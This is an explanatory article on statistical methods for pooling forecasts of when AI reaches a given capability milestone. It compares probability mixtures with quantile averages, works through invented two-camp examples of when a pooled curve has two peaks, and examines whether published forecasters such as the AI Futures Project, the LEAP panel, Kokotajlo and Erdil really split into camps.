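# Should a pooled forecast of AI's arrival date have two peaks when forecasters split into camps?

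## What does it mean to pool two camps' forecasts of when AI will arrive?

Forecast pooling combines several people's forecasts of one event into a single forecast. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. Each guess was a single number, and most people would average such numbers in the same way. A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability usually spreads probability over many possible dates, and there is more than one way to average such forecasts. The choice of method matters most when the forecasters fall into two groups, one expecting the event soon and the other decades later.

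Published forecasts can be more than two decades apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines this as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

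A milestone is the defined level of AI capability whose date people are forecasting. These two dates are for different milestones, so nobody should average them directly. But suppose two groups disagreed by that much about the same milestone, with a short camp expecting it soon and a long camp expecting it much later. A planner who wants to combine their forecasts into one curve has to decide what to average.

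### Reading a forecast that covers many dates

An arrival-date distribution is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when AI will reach the milestone. There are two common ways to draw it. One plots the cumulative probability F(x), which is the probability that AI reaches the milestone by date x, so the curve can only rise or stay level. The other plots the density, which shows how the probability spreads over dates. The area under the density between two dates is the probability of arrival between them. Its height is a rate, so a density of 10% per year at some date means about a 10% chance of arrival in the year around that date. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets users switch a forecast between the two displays.

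A peak, or mode, is a date at which the density is higher than at the dates just before and after. The quantile Q(p) is the date at which the forecaster's cumulative curve reaches probability p. The median is the 50% quantile, and the mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by their probability.

The peak, median and mean of a forecast fall on the same date when its curve is symmetrical with one peak, but on different dates when the curve is lopsided, so readers who mistake one for another can misread the forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, for example, later added a note to their scenario *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, while their medians were somewhat later.

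F and Q describe the same curve, so asking a forecaster for either should produce the same forecast, but in practice it may not. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Half of them received dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied probabilities. The other half received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied dates. For machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the pooled 50% date was 34 years ahead in the first group and 17 years ahead in the second. Any distortion that the questions introduce into individual forecasts carries over into the pool.

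### Two ways to average

The first pool averages probabilities. For each date x,

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x),

where F₁ and F₂ are the two camps' cumulative probabilities and w₁ and w₂ are the camp weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. In words: pick a date, ask each camp how likely arrival is by then, and average the answers. The result is the mixture, which statisticians also call the linear opinion pool; Wang and colleagues trace it at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. Its density is simply the weighted average of the camps' densities.

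Grace and colleagues pooled their survey responses by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and taking the mean of the curves. This gave a 10% chance of the every-task milestone by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The second pool averages dates. For each cumulative probability p,

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p).

For a given probability, the quantile average takes the date by which each camp's forecast reaches that probability and averages the two dates. It is also called the Vincent average, after a biologist who used the method in 1912. On a chart of cumulative probability with dates along the bottom, the mixture averages the camps' curves vertically and the quantile average averages them horizontally. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the two rules this way for models of infectious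 disease, and argue that each rests on a different assumption about what disagreement between sources means.

### An invented pair of camps

To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the short camp's distribution is a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 2 years, and the long camp's is a normal curve with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of 6 years. Each camp has a weight of one half. Each year refers to its first day, so "before 2031" means before 1 January 2031.

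The mixture's cumulative probability at each date is the average of the two camps' cumulative probabilities. The start of 2031 is one standard deviation above the short camp's mean, where the cumulative probability is 84%, and two and a third standard deviations below the long camp's mean, where it is 1%, so the average is 43%. At 2033 the camps' probabilities are 97.7% and 2.3%, which average to exactly 50%, so 2033 is the mixture's median. The curve then nearly flattens, reaching only 55% by 2037, because almost all of the short camp's probability falls before 2033 and most of the long camp's falls after 2037.

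Seen as a density, the mixture has a peak near 2029 of about 10% per year, a trough near 2035 of about 0.9% per year, and a second peak near 2045 of about 3.3% per year. The second peak is lower although the weights are equal, since the long camp spreads its half of the probability over three times the range. (Some mixtures of two camps have only one peak; it depends on how far apart the camps are for their widths.)

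The quantile average takes less work. Let z stand for the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal curve reaches cumulative probability p: about −1.28 for 10%, 0 for 50% and +1.28 for 90%. The short camp's quantiles are then 2029 + 2z and the long camp's are 2045 + 6z. Half of each gives

Q(p) = 2037 + 4z,

which is a normal curve with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 4 years. It has one peak, at 2037.

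| Illustration | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2029 | 2045 | 2037 | 2037 |
| Standard deviation (years) | 2 | 6 | 9.2 | 4 |
| 10% quantile | 2026.4 | 2037.3 | 2027.3 | 2031.9 |
| Median | 2029 | 2045 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 90% quantile | 2031.6 | 2052.7 | 2050.0 | 2042.1 |
| Peaks | 2029 | 2045 | near 2029 and 2045 | 2037 |
| Probability of arrival before 2031 | 84% | 1% | 43% | 7% |

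The pooled curve in this example has a single peak because a quantile average of normal curves is always normal, however far apart the camps' forecasts are. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) set out the general result in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*. If curves belong to one family and differ only in centre and spread, their quantile average belongs to that family too.

Quantile averaging can produce a peak at a date neither camp favours because it combines the camps' densities at matching quantiles rather than at the same date. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the pooled density at each quantile is the harmonic mean of the camps' densities at that quantile. (The harmonic mean of two numbers is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, and it is closer to the smaller one.) In the illustration, the short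 camp's density is 19.9% per year at its median, 2029, and the long camp's is 6.6% per year at its median, 2045. The harmonic mean of these is 10.0% per year, which is the height of the pooled curve at 2037. The calculation does not use the camps' own densities at 2037, which are 2.7% per year for the long camp and under 0.01% for the short camp.

### The same mean, very different spreads

Both pools in the table have a mean of 2037. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance (the square of the standard deviation). Readers who see only the mean of a pooled forecast therefore can't tell which pool was used.

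The mixture's variance has two parts:

variance = (w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂²) + (w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + w₂(μ₂ − μ)²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the camps' means, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, and μ the pooled mean. The first bracket is the average variance within the camps and the second is the variance between their means. In the illustration the first is (4 + 36)/2 = 20. Each camp's mean lies 8 years from 2037, so the second is 64. The total is 84, whose square root is about 9.2 years. More than three quarters of the mixture's variance comes from the camps' disagreement with each other, and less than a quarter from the doubt that either camp has about its own forecast.

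Cooke proves that the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the sources' means are. For two normal curves, its standard deviation is the average of the camps' standard deviations, here (2 + 6)/2 = 4 years, which makes the variance 16. If the mean of the invented long camp moves from 2045 to 2085 and its standard deviation stays at 6, the mean of the quantile average moves to 2057, but its standard deviation is still 4 years. The mixture's standard deviation grows from 9.2 to about 28 years.

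The quantile average's variance of 16 is slightly below the average variance within the camps, which was 20. Cooke shows that it can never exceed that average, and for normal curves the two are equal only when the camps have equal spreads. In a summary table, Howerton and colleagues give the two as equal whenever all the curves belong to one family, but this is correct only when the spreads are equal. Their own example combines standard deviations of 10 and 5 into one of 7.5, so the variance is 56.25, while the average of the two original variances is 62.5.

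The choice of pooling method can drastically change the probability of arrival by a given date. With the same two forecasts and the same weights, the chance of arrival before 2031 is 43% under the mixture and 7% under the quantile average. By 2045 the order has reversed, with 75% under the mixture and 98% under the quantile average. The quantile average has 68% of its probability in the eight years from 2033 to 2041, while the short camp gave that period 2% and the long camp gave it 23%.

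### What the normal curves leave out

Normal curves keep the arithmetic simple, but they represent real forecasts poorly in a few ways. For example, they have no earliest date, so they give some probability to dates that have already passed. The invented short camp's curve gives a 16% chance of arrival before 2027, and at the end of 2026 nearly all of those dates are in the past.

Real forecasts also tend to be skewed, with a long tail towards later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, assuming arrival before 2100, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The gap between the first quartile and the median is 11 years, while the gap between the median and the third quartile is 15. Grace and colleagues allowed for skew by fitting each respondent's answers with a gamma curve, which starts at the present and can decline slowly towards later dates.

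The rule about averaging standard deviations no longer holds exactly for skewed curves, but survey data show a similar contrast between pools. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine learning researchers, also fitted gamma curves but pooled them by taking the median of the curves' parameters. This method is related to averaging quantiles, which for normal curves gives the same result as averaging the parameters. The pooled cumulative curve was steeper than the one from averaging probabilities at each year, meaning the forecast was more concentrated in time, but the two curves had similar 50% dates. The paper suggests that the gamma curve's own behaviour may explain part of the steepness, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

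The milestone may also never arrive. The institute's median expert gave an 80% probability of artificial general intelligence before 2100, leaving 20% for later or never. Treating the panel's medians as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right, gives a 40% probability of arrival by 2050 (half of 80%) and an overall median between 2050 and 2065. Metaculus allows for late or no arrival with an open upper bound, which lets forecasters place probability beyond the last date on the chart.

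Any probability on "never" leaves a forecast without a finite mean, and the two pools treat it differently. Suppose the invented long camp gave 20% to "never" and the short camp gave it nothing. The mixture averages the two figures, giving 10%. The quantile average gives the full 20%, because above a cumulative probability of 80% the long camp has no date to average. Cutting the long camp's weight to a tenth would lower the mixture's figure to 2% but leave the quantile average's at 20%. A forecaster can avoid this by averaging only the dates that assume arrival, but must then pool the probability of arrival separately.

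## When does averaging two camps' probabilities produce two peaks?

Two camps can expect the milestone at different dates and still produce a mixture with only one peak. The mixture's density falls after the short camp's peak, and a second peak appears only if the density later rises again. For that to happen, the long camp's curve must climb faster than the short camp's curve drops, after each is scaled by its camp's weight. This may never happen if the camps are close together or their forecasts are wide.

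Statistics textbooks often wrongly use the combined heights of men and women as an example of a curve with two peaks. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, checked the claim against US survey data for people in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of just under 3 inches. An equal mixture of two normal curves with those values has one peak, because the averages differ by 5.2 inches and two peaks would need a difference of about 6.1.

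### The condition for normal curves

A mixture of two normal curves with equal weights and the same standard deviation s has two peaks if and only if the means differ by more than 2s. Schilling and colleagues trace this result to a 1904 paper by Helguero. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) credits Cohen (1953) and Eisenberger (1964) with some of the first explicit conditions.

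The proof depends on a normal curve bending downwards within one standard deviation, s, of its mean and upwards further out. By symmetry, the mixture is level at the midpoint between the two means. If the means are more than 2s apart, the midpoint is more than s from each of them, so both curves bend upwards there and the mixture has a trough. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards there and the midpoint is the single peak.

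Just past the threshold, the trough is hard to see. When the means are 2.4s apart, it is only about 9% lower than the peaks. According to Schilling and colleagues, a 36% dip requires a separation of about 3s.

When the spreads are equal, unequal weights raise the required separation, because the larger camp's tail can hide the smaller camp's peak. The threshold rises from 2s to about 2.4s when one camp has 60% of the weight, 2.7s when it has 70%, and 3.3s when it has 90%.

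When the spreads differ, the sum of the two standard deviations is a reasonable first estimate of how far apart the means must be to produce two peaks. Schilling and colleagues tabulate the factor by which to multiply that sum. If one curve is half as wide as the other, the factor is 0.96 when the narrower curve has 30% of the weight, 1.08 when it has half and 1.19 when it has 70%. More weight on the narrower curve makes a second peak harder to get because the wider curve's peak is already low.

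The two invented camps have equal weights and standard deviations of 2 and 6 years, so their mixture has two peaks only if their means are more than about 7.4 years apart. The means are 16 years apart, well above that threshold. If they were less than about 5 years apart, the mixture would have one peak whatever the weights.

*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* gives a method for finding which weights produce two peaks when two given curves are averaged. For the invented pair, practically any weight on the short camp above about 2.5% produces two. Even if the long camp's weight were only 1%, the average would still have a peak near 2045, but its height would be 0.07% per year, compared with almost 20% for the peak near 2029. The number of peaks therefore indicates little about how much probability lies around each one.

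### Skewed forecasts

Many AI forecasts have a long tail of later dates, which a lognormal curve can represent simply. A wait, in years from now, is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal curve. Let M be the median wait and s, the log-spread, be the standard deviation of the wait's natural logarithm. The wait then has about a two-thirds chance of falling between M/eˢ and M × eˢ. The factor eˢ is about 1.6 when s is 0.5 and 2.5 when s is 0.9.

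The density over years is

f(t) = 1/(t s√(2π)) × exp(−(ln t − ln M)²/(2s²)).

The 1/t at the front is what separates this from an ordinary normal curve. Write y for ln t and m for ln M. Since 1/t is the same as exp(−y), it can go inside the exponential, and completing the square gives

−y − (y − m)²/(2s²) = −(y − m + s²)²/(2s²) − m + s²/2.

The first term on the right describes a normal curve in y with mean m − s² and standard deviation s. The second multiplies its height by exp(−m), which is 1/M, and the third is the same for both camps if they share a log-spread. So the mixture's density over years is a constant times

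(w₁/M₁) × N(y; m₁ − s², s) + (w₂/M₂) × N(y; m₂ − s², s),

where N(y; a, s) is the normal density with mean a and standard deviation s. Both means have moved by s², so the distance between them is still ln(M₂/M₁). The weights have changed from w₁ and w₂ to w₁/M₁ and w₂/M₂, which favours the short camp. Because y rises whenever t does, the curve has the same number of peaks whether its height is plotted against y or t.

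The condition for normal curves now applies, so the average has two peaks only if ln(M₂/M₁) exceeds 2s, meaning the ratio of the medians exceeds e²ˢ. That threshold is about 2.7 when s is 0.5 and about 6 when s is 0.9.

These ratios are minimums, and they are enough only when the tilted weights are equal, which requires the long camp's weight to be M₂/M₁ times the short camp's. If the camps start with equal weights, the tilt makes a second peak harder to produce, and the ratio must be much larger, above about 4.6 when s is 0.5 and above about 28 when s is 0.9.

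The invented camps can be given lognormal curves instead of normal ones, with the same medians. Counting from the start of 2027, the median waits are 2 and 18 years, a ratio of 9. With equal weights and a log-spread of 0.5, the mixture has peaks in mid-2028 and around the start of 2041. With a log-spread of 0.9, it has only one peak, in late 2027, even though the camps' medians are still 16 years apart. At this log-spread, the mixture has two peaks only if the short camp's weight is between about 7% and 14%.

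If the camps have different log-spreads, each mean moves by the square of its own log-spread. When the long camp is more uncertain, its mean moves further towards the short camp, which makes two peaks even less likely. Došlá (2009), in *Conditions for Bimodality and Multimodality of a Mixture of Two Unimodal Densities*, derives explicit criteria for when mixtures of lognormal, gamma and several other kinds of curve have more than one peak.

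### The same forecast can have one peak or two

If a chart shows waiting times on a logarithmic axis, the distance from 1 year to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. The curve then has to show probability per unit of log-time, which is the density per year multiplied by the waiting time in years. This multiplication raises the curve more at later dates and can create a second peak.

With a log-spread of 0.9 and equal weights, the average of the invented lognormal pair has one peak when plotted over calendar years and two when plotted over the logarithm of the wait. The two peaks are at waits of about 2.3 and 15 years, and the trough between them, at 6 years, is about a tenth lower. The probability of arrival within 6 years is 50% on either axis, because changing the axis stretches some periods and squeezes others without moving probability between them.

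Economists have had a similar problem with national incomes, where the number of peaks can depend on the scale. Earlier researchers had found two peaks and interpreted them as a rich club and a poor club. Vollmer, Holzmann and Schwaiger (2012), in *Peaks vs. Components*, examined income per person in 151 countries from 1970 to 2009. For 1985, the smoothed curve had two peaks when incomes were in dollars and three when they were in logarithms. For the years from 1991, tests mostly indicated three peaks in dollars and one in logarithms. Vollmer and colleagues recommend counting the mixture's component distributions instead, because changing the scale doesn't change that number. By the same reasoning, a mixture of two camps' forecasts still contains two camps even when the chart shows one peak.

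The choice of scale changes only the shape of a mixture, but it changes both the shape and the probabilities of a quantile average. For example, averaging median waits of 2 and 18 years gives 10 years, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 6. Anyone publishing a quantile average therefore needs to state whether they averaged dates or the logarithms of waiting times.

### What fills or hides the trough

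Forecasters who sit between the camps add density where the mixture has least. Suppose a middle group with a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of 4 years joins the original normal pair. It gets a fifth of the weight, and the two camps split the rest equally. The trough, the lowest density between the peaks, rises from 0.9% to 2.6% per year. The later peak drops slightly, from 3.3% to 3.1% per year, and moves from 2045 to about 2039. The trough is now about 17% lower than the later peak, compared with 72% before. A middle group with a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 3 years would instead add a small third peak.

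A bar chart can hide a real trough. The table shows the share of the original invented mixture in each ten-year bin, for two choices of starting year.

| Illustration | First bin | Second bin | Third bin | Fourth bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins starting in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050 | 35% | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Bins starting in 2025, 2035, 2045 and 2055 | 51% | 23% | 23% | 2% |

The bins that start in 2020 show a dip in the 2030s. Moving the bin edges by five years removes the dip without changing the forecast. Five-year bins starting in 2025 would bring the dip back, with 8% in 2035–2040 and 15% in each of the next two bins.

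Smoothing has a similar effect. The usual method replaces each point on the curve with a small normal curve and adds these up. As Vollmer and colleagues note, Silverman showed in 1981 that widening the small curves never increases the number of peaks in an estimate made from data. In the invented mixture, smoothing with a standard deviation of 6 years widens the camps' standard deviations from 2 and 6 years to 6.3 and 8.5, which leaves the means too close together for two peaks.

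### Peaks without camps

The opposite mistake is to see camps where there are none. Suppose five forecasters have means of 2029, 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045, which are evenly spaced and so don't suggest camps. Their mixture has five peaks, one per person, if each forecast has a standard deviation of 1 year, but only one peak if each has a standard deviation of 3 years. Améndola and colleagues report a proof that a mixture of k normal curves over a single variable has at most k peaks, so a pool of many overconfident forecasters can have many peaks.

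Small samples create false peaks in histograms too. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1964 exercise in which Murphy drew 12 histograms, each from 50 random values from a normal curve. They judge that about eight were irregular enough to look two-peaked. They also show a histogram of heights reported by 77 male students, with a spike at six feet that they attribute to rounding up. Forecasters who like round years such as 2030 and 2050 could produce similar spikes.

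A histogram of forecasters' median dates is easy to confuse with a pooled forecast, but it leaves out each person's own uncertainty, so it can show two clear clusters when the mixture of the full forecasts has one peak. In simulations, Schilling and colleagues found that two groups of at least 25 people, with means three standard deviations apart, usually produced two recognisable peaks. With fewer people or a smaller gap, the shape of a histogram is weak evidence of camps.

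### Can a quantile average have two peaks?

A quantile average of normal curves is itself normal, so it has one peak whether or not these separation conditions are met. Fakoor and colleagues plot both kinds of average as the weight shifts from one normal curve to another. One peak of the mixture shrinks as the other grows, while the quantile average has a single peak that moves across the gap. For the invented pair, that peak is at 2037 with equal weights and at 2033 if the short camp has three quarters of the weight.

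Many skewed curves behave the same way. If two camps' forecasts are lognormal with the same log-spread, their quantile average is also lognormal. The pair with median waits of 2 and 18 years therefore produces a curve with one peak and a median of 10 years.

The pooled density also has one peak for a more general reason. At each cumulative probability p, it is a harmonic mean of the camps' densities, so its reciprocal is the weighted average of their reciprocals. The height of a camp's curve at its p quantile changes with p at a rate equal to the slope of the logarithm of its density. If that slope only falls as the date gets later, as it does for normal curves and for gamma curves that start from zero, the reciprocal of the height is a U-shaped (convex) function of p. An average of convex functions is convex, so the reciprocal of the pooled density has one lowest point, where the pooled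 density peaks.

A forecaster whose own curve has two peaks breaks this condition. Suppose one forecaster adopts the invented mixture as a personal forecast, expecting arrival around either 2029 or 2045, and another has a normal curve with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 4 years. At a cumulative probability of 52%, the first forecaster's density is at its trough of 0.9% per year and the second's is 10% per year. The equal-weight quantile average has a density there of 1.7% per year, the harmonic mean of the two. This trough falls near 2036, between peaks of about 9% per year near 2032 and about 5% per year near 2042.

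The trough remains because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. Cutting the first forecaster's weight to 5% makes the trough much shallower, at 6.7% per year, but the density still rises to about 8.4% per year afterwards. So quantile averaging removes a trough caused by disagreement between people with one-peaked forecasts, but can keep one caused by a single person's doubt about which of two stories is true. If both forecasters adopted the invented mixture, the quantile average would match it exactly, with both peaks.

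## Are AI forecasters in fact split into two camps?

A mixture of AI forecasts will have two peaks only if the forecasters' dates are far apart compared with each person's uncertainty, and few forecasts fall in between. Published forecasts run from 2027 to the second half of the century, but many fall in the middle, and some forecasters at one end give a fair amount of probability to dates at the other. Part of the gap also arises because the forecasts answer different questions.

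### The short end

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that a stronger milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

These dates are new. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier,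 even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

They then extrapolated several trends, which mostly pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their model, keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027.

The group's agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that Kokotajlo set one of his inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher. Their forecasts also had long tails. Halstead gave an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That left a 20% chance of a later date, even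 though this milestone is easier than the superhuman researcher.

### The long end

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panellists estimated how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The institute defines AGI as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks.

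The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. Combining this with the quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so the panel shows no real divide between AI specialists and general forecasters.

Medians cannot show whether the experts form clusters. A median of 2050 could come from a panel bunched around 2050, or from one with 40% of its members near 2030 and the rest spread from the late 2040s onwards.

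The clearest evidence for two camps is the gap between this panel's forecasts and those of the heads of AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes one such warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. If Amodei and the median expert had the same milestone in mind, their forecasts would barely overlap.

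### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the same question

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is a prominent member of the long camp. That November, Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He asked them about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil thinks the chance is around 20%.

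They disagree mainly about the chance of what researchers call a software-only singularity. Even if the stock of computing hardware and, roughly, the supply of real-world data stayed fixed, better AIs might find more efficient ways to use both, which would produce still better AIs. This loop could run for a long time or soon fizzle out. Erdil says that if it keeps running, the world might get ten years of progress in six months, but he thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that a large acceleration will probably follow. He expects present weaknesses, such as AI's need for so much training data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

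According to Patel, the two agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge. Their dates sound much further apart because Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. An intelligence explosion and full automation are different events, but if the first would soon lead to the second, Erdil's figures together imply a 20% probability before 2029, 30% from then until 2040, and 50% later. That averages almost 10% per year up to 2029 and less than 3% per year over the next eleven years.

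The hypothetical long-timeline camp in the illustration puts only a 0.4% probability on AI arriving before 2029. Erdil's probability is about fifty times as high. If his forecast were pooled with Kokotajlo's, any early peak would therefore come partly from Erdil.

### Three forecasts from 2023

In an earlier comparison, in 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Three people are far too few to reveal clusters, but all three at least answered the same question at the same time.

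In his essay for Forethought, Ord plots the three curves together and observes that they have the same skewed shape, stretched by different amounts. He also notes that they overlap a lot despite their very different medians.

If the curves are roughly lognormal, this observation makes the separation test easy to apply. Stretching a lognormal curve multiplies every waiting time by the same number and leaves the log-spread unchanged, so the three forecasts differ only in their medians. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians differ by a factor of ten. With equal weights, the average of their curves has two peaks over calendar years only if the log-spread is below about 0.69. Each forecaster would have to be about two-thirds sure that the wait would be between half and twice his median. Adding Cotra's curve with the same weight lowers the limit to about 0.41, so each would have to be about two-thirds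 sure that the wait would be within a factor of 1.5 of the median.

Their forecasts seem to be much wider than that. Ord reproduces one that Kokotajlo made before the November update, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gave a 10% chance within 1 year, a median of 4 years and a 10% chance of more than 25 years. A lognormal curve fitted to the early half of this forecast has a log-spread of about 1.1, and one fitted to the late half has a log-spread of about 1.4. Erdil's 2026 figures imply a log-spread between 1.2 and 2.2, depending on which of his early probabilities one uses. With spreads like these, the pooled forecast over calendar years has one peak.

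(On a logarithmic time axis it would be a closer call. With a log-spread of 1.1, two equally weighted forecasts have two peaks if their medians are more than about 9 times apart, and Kokotajlo's and Erdil's were 10 times apart. Cotra's curve would fill the dip.)

Erdil's median has since moved from about 2063 to 2045 and then to 2040. Kokotajlo's moved later and then came back to about 2027 or 2028. The gap between them has shrunk from 36 years to 12 or 13, but the ratio of their waiting times has changed much less because Kokotajlo's wait has also shrunk. Erdil's median wait was 10 times Kokotajlo's in 2023 and is now 6 to 13 times as long. For skewed forecasts, the separation test depends on this ratio, so the narrower gap in years does not by itself mean that the two curves have merged.

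### Splits that the questions create

Other forecasters fall in between. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI development. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that forecasts on Metaculus, from almost 2,000 responses, averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Ord's median is 2038.

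| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | Median 2033 |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
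| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Neighbouring dates in this list are at most seven years apart. However, the list is not a random sample, and a crowd's median can fall in the middle even when few of its members' forecasts do. The rows also differ in several ways that could make forecasters look more divided than they are.

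The choice of milestone matters most. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, from a system with particular abilities to human extinction. Forecasters who expect a software-only singularity put several of these close together, since they think an AI that can do AI research would soon build one that can do everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect outside constraints to delay it, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields other than AI research. Someone could therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and full automation in 2045. The same group might form one cluster when asked about the researcher and two when asked about full automation.

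Some of the disagreement remains when the milestone is fixed. Tadepalli also doubts that AI was the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. He thinks extra computing power for experiments was probably about as important. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, which he finds implausible. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. From these answers, he calculates that AI made them only about 1.3 times faster.

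Forecasts also rest on different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures Project's figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group made this explicit only in August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group's earlier materials had implied the opposite. The LEAP question has no such condition. Two people with the same view of the technology would give different dates if only one allowed for regulation or other deliberate delays.

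Survey dates matter because forecasts have been changing quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The LEAP panellists answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic. Their median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Comparing the panel's answers from May with the AI Futures Project's from November therefore probably overstates the gap. Kokotajlo and Erdil still differed in their discussion, where timing was not a problem.

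Question wording can move dates by a similar amount. Asking for probabilities instead of dates doubled the median wait in Grace and colleagues' survey, while Cotra's median wait in 2023 was about three times Kokotajlo's. The LEAP question asks when most of a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could push answers later because agreement may lag behind the technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a related problem with an earlier LEAP question, which asked what share of panellists in 2030 would say progress had been rapid. The report had treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. The LEAP team corrected the report's wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

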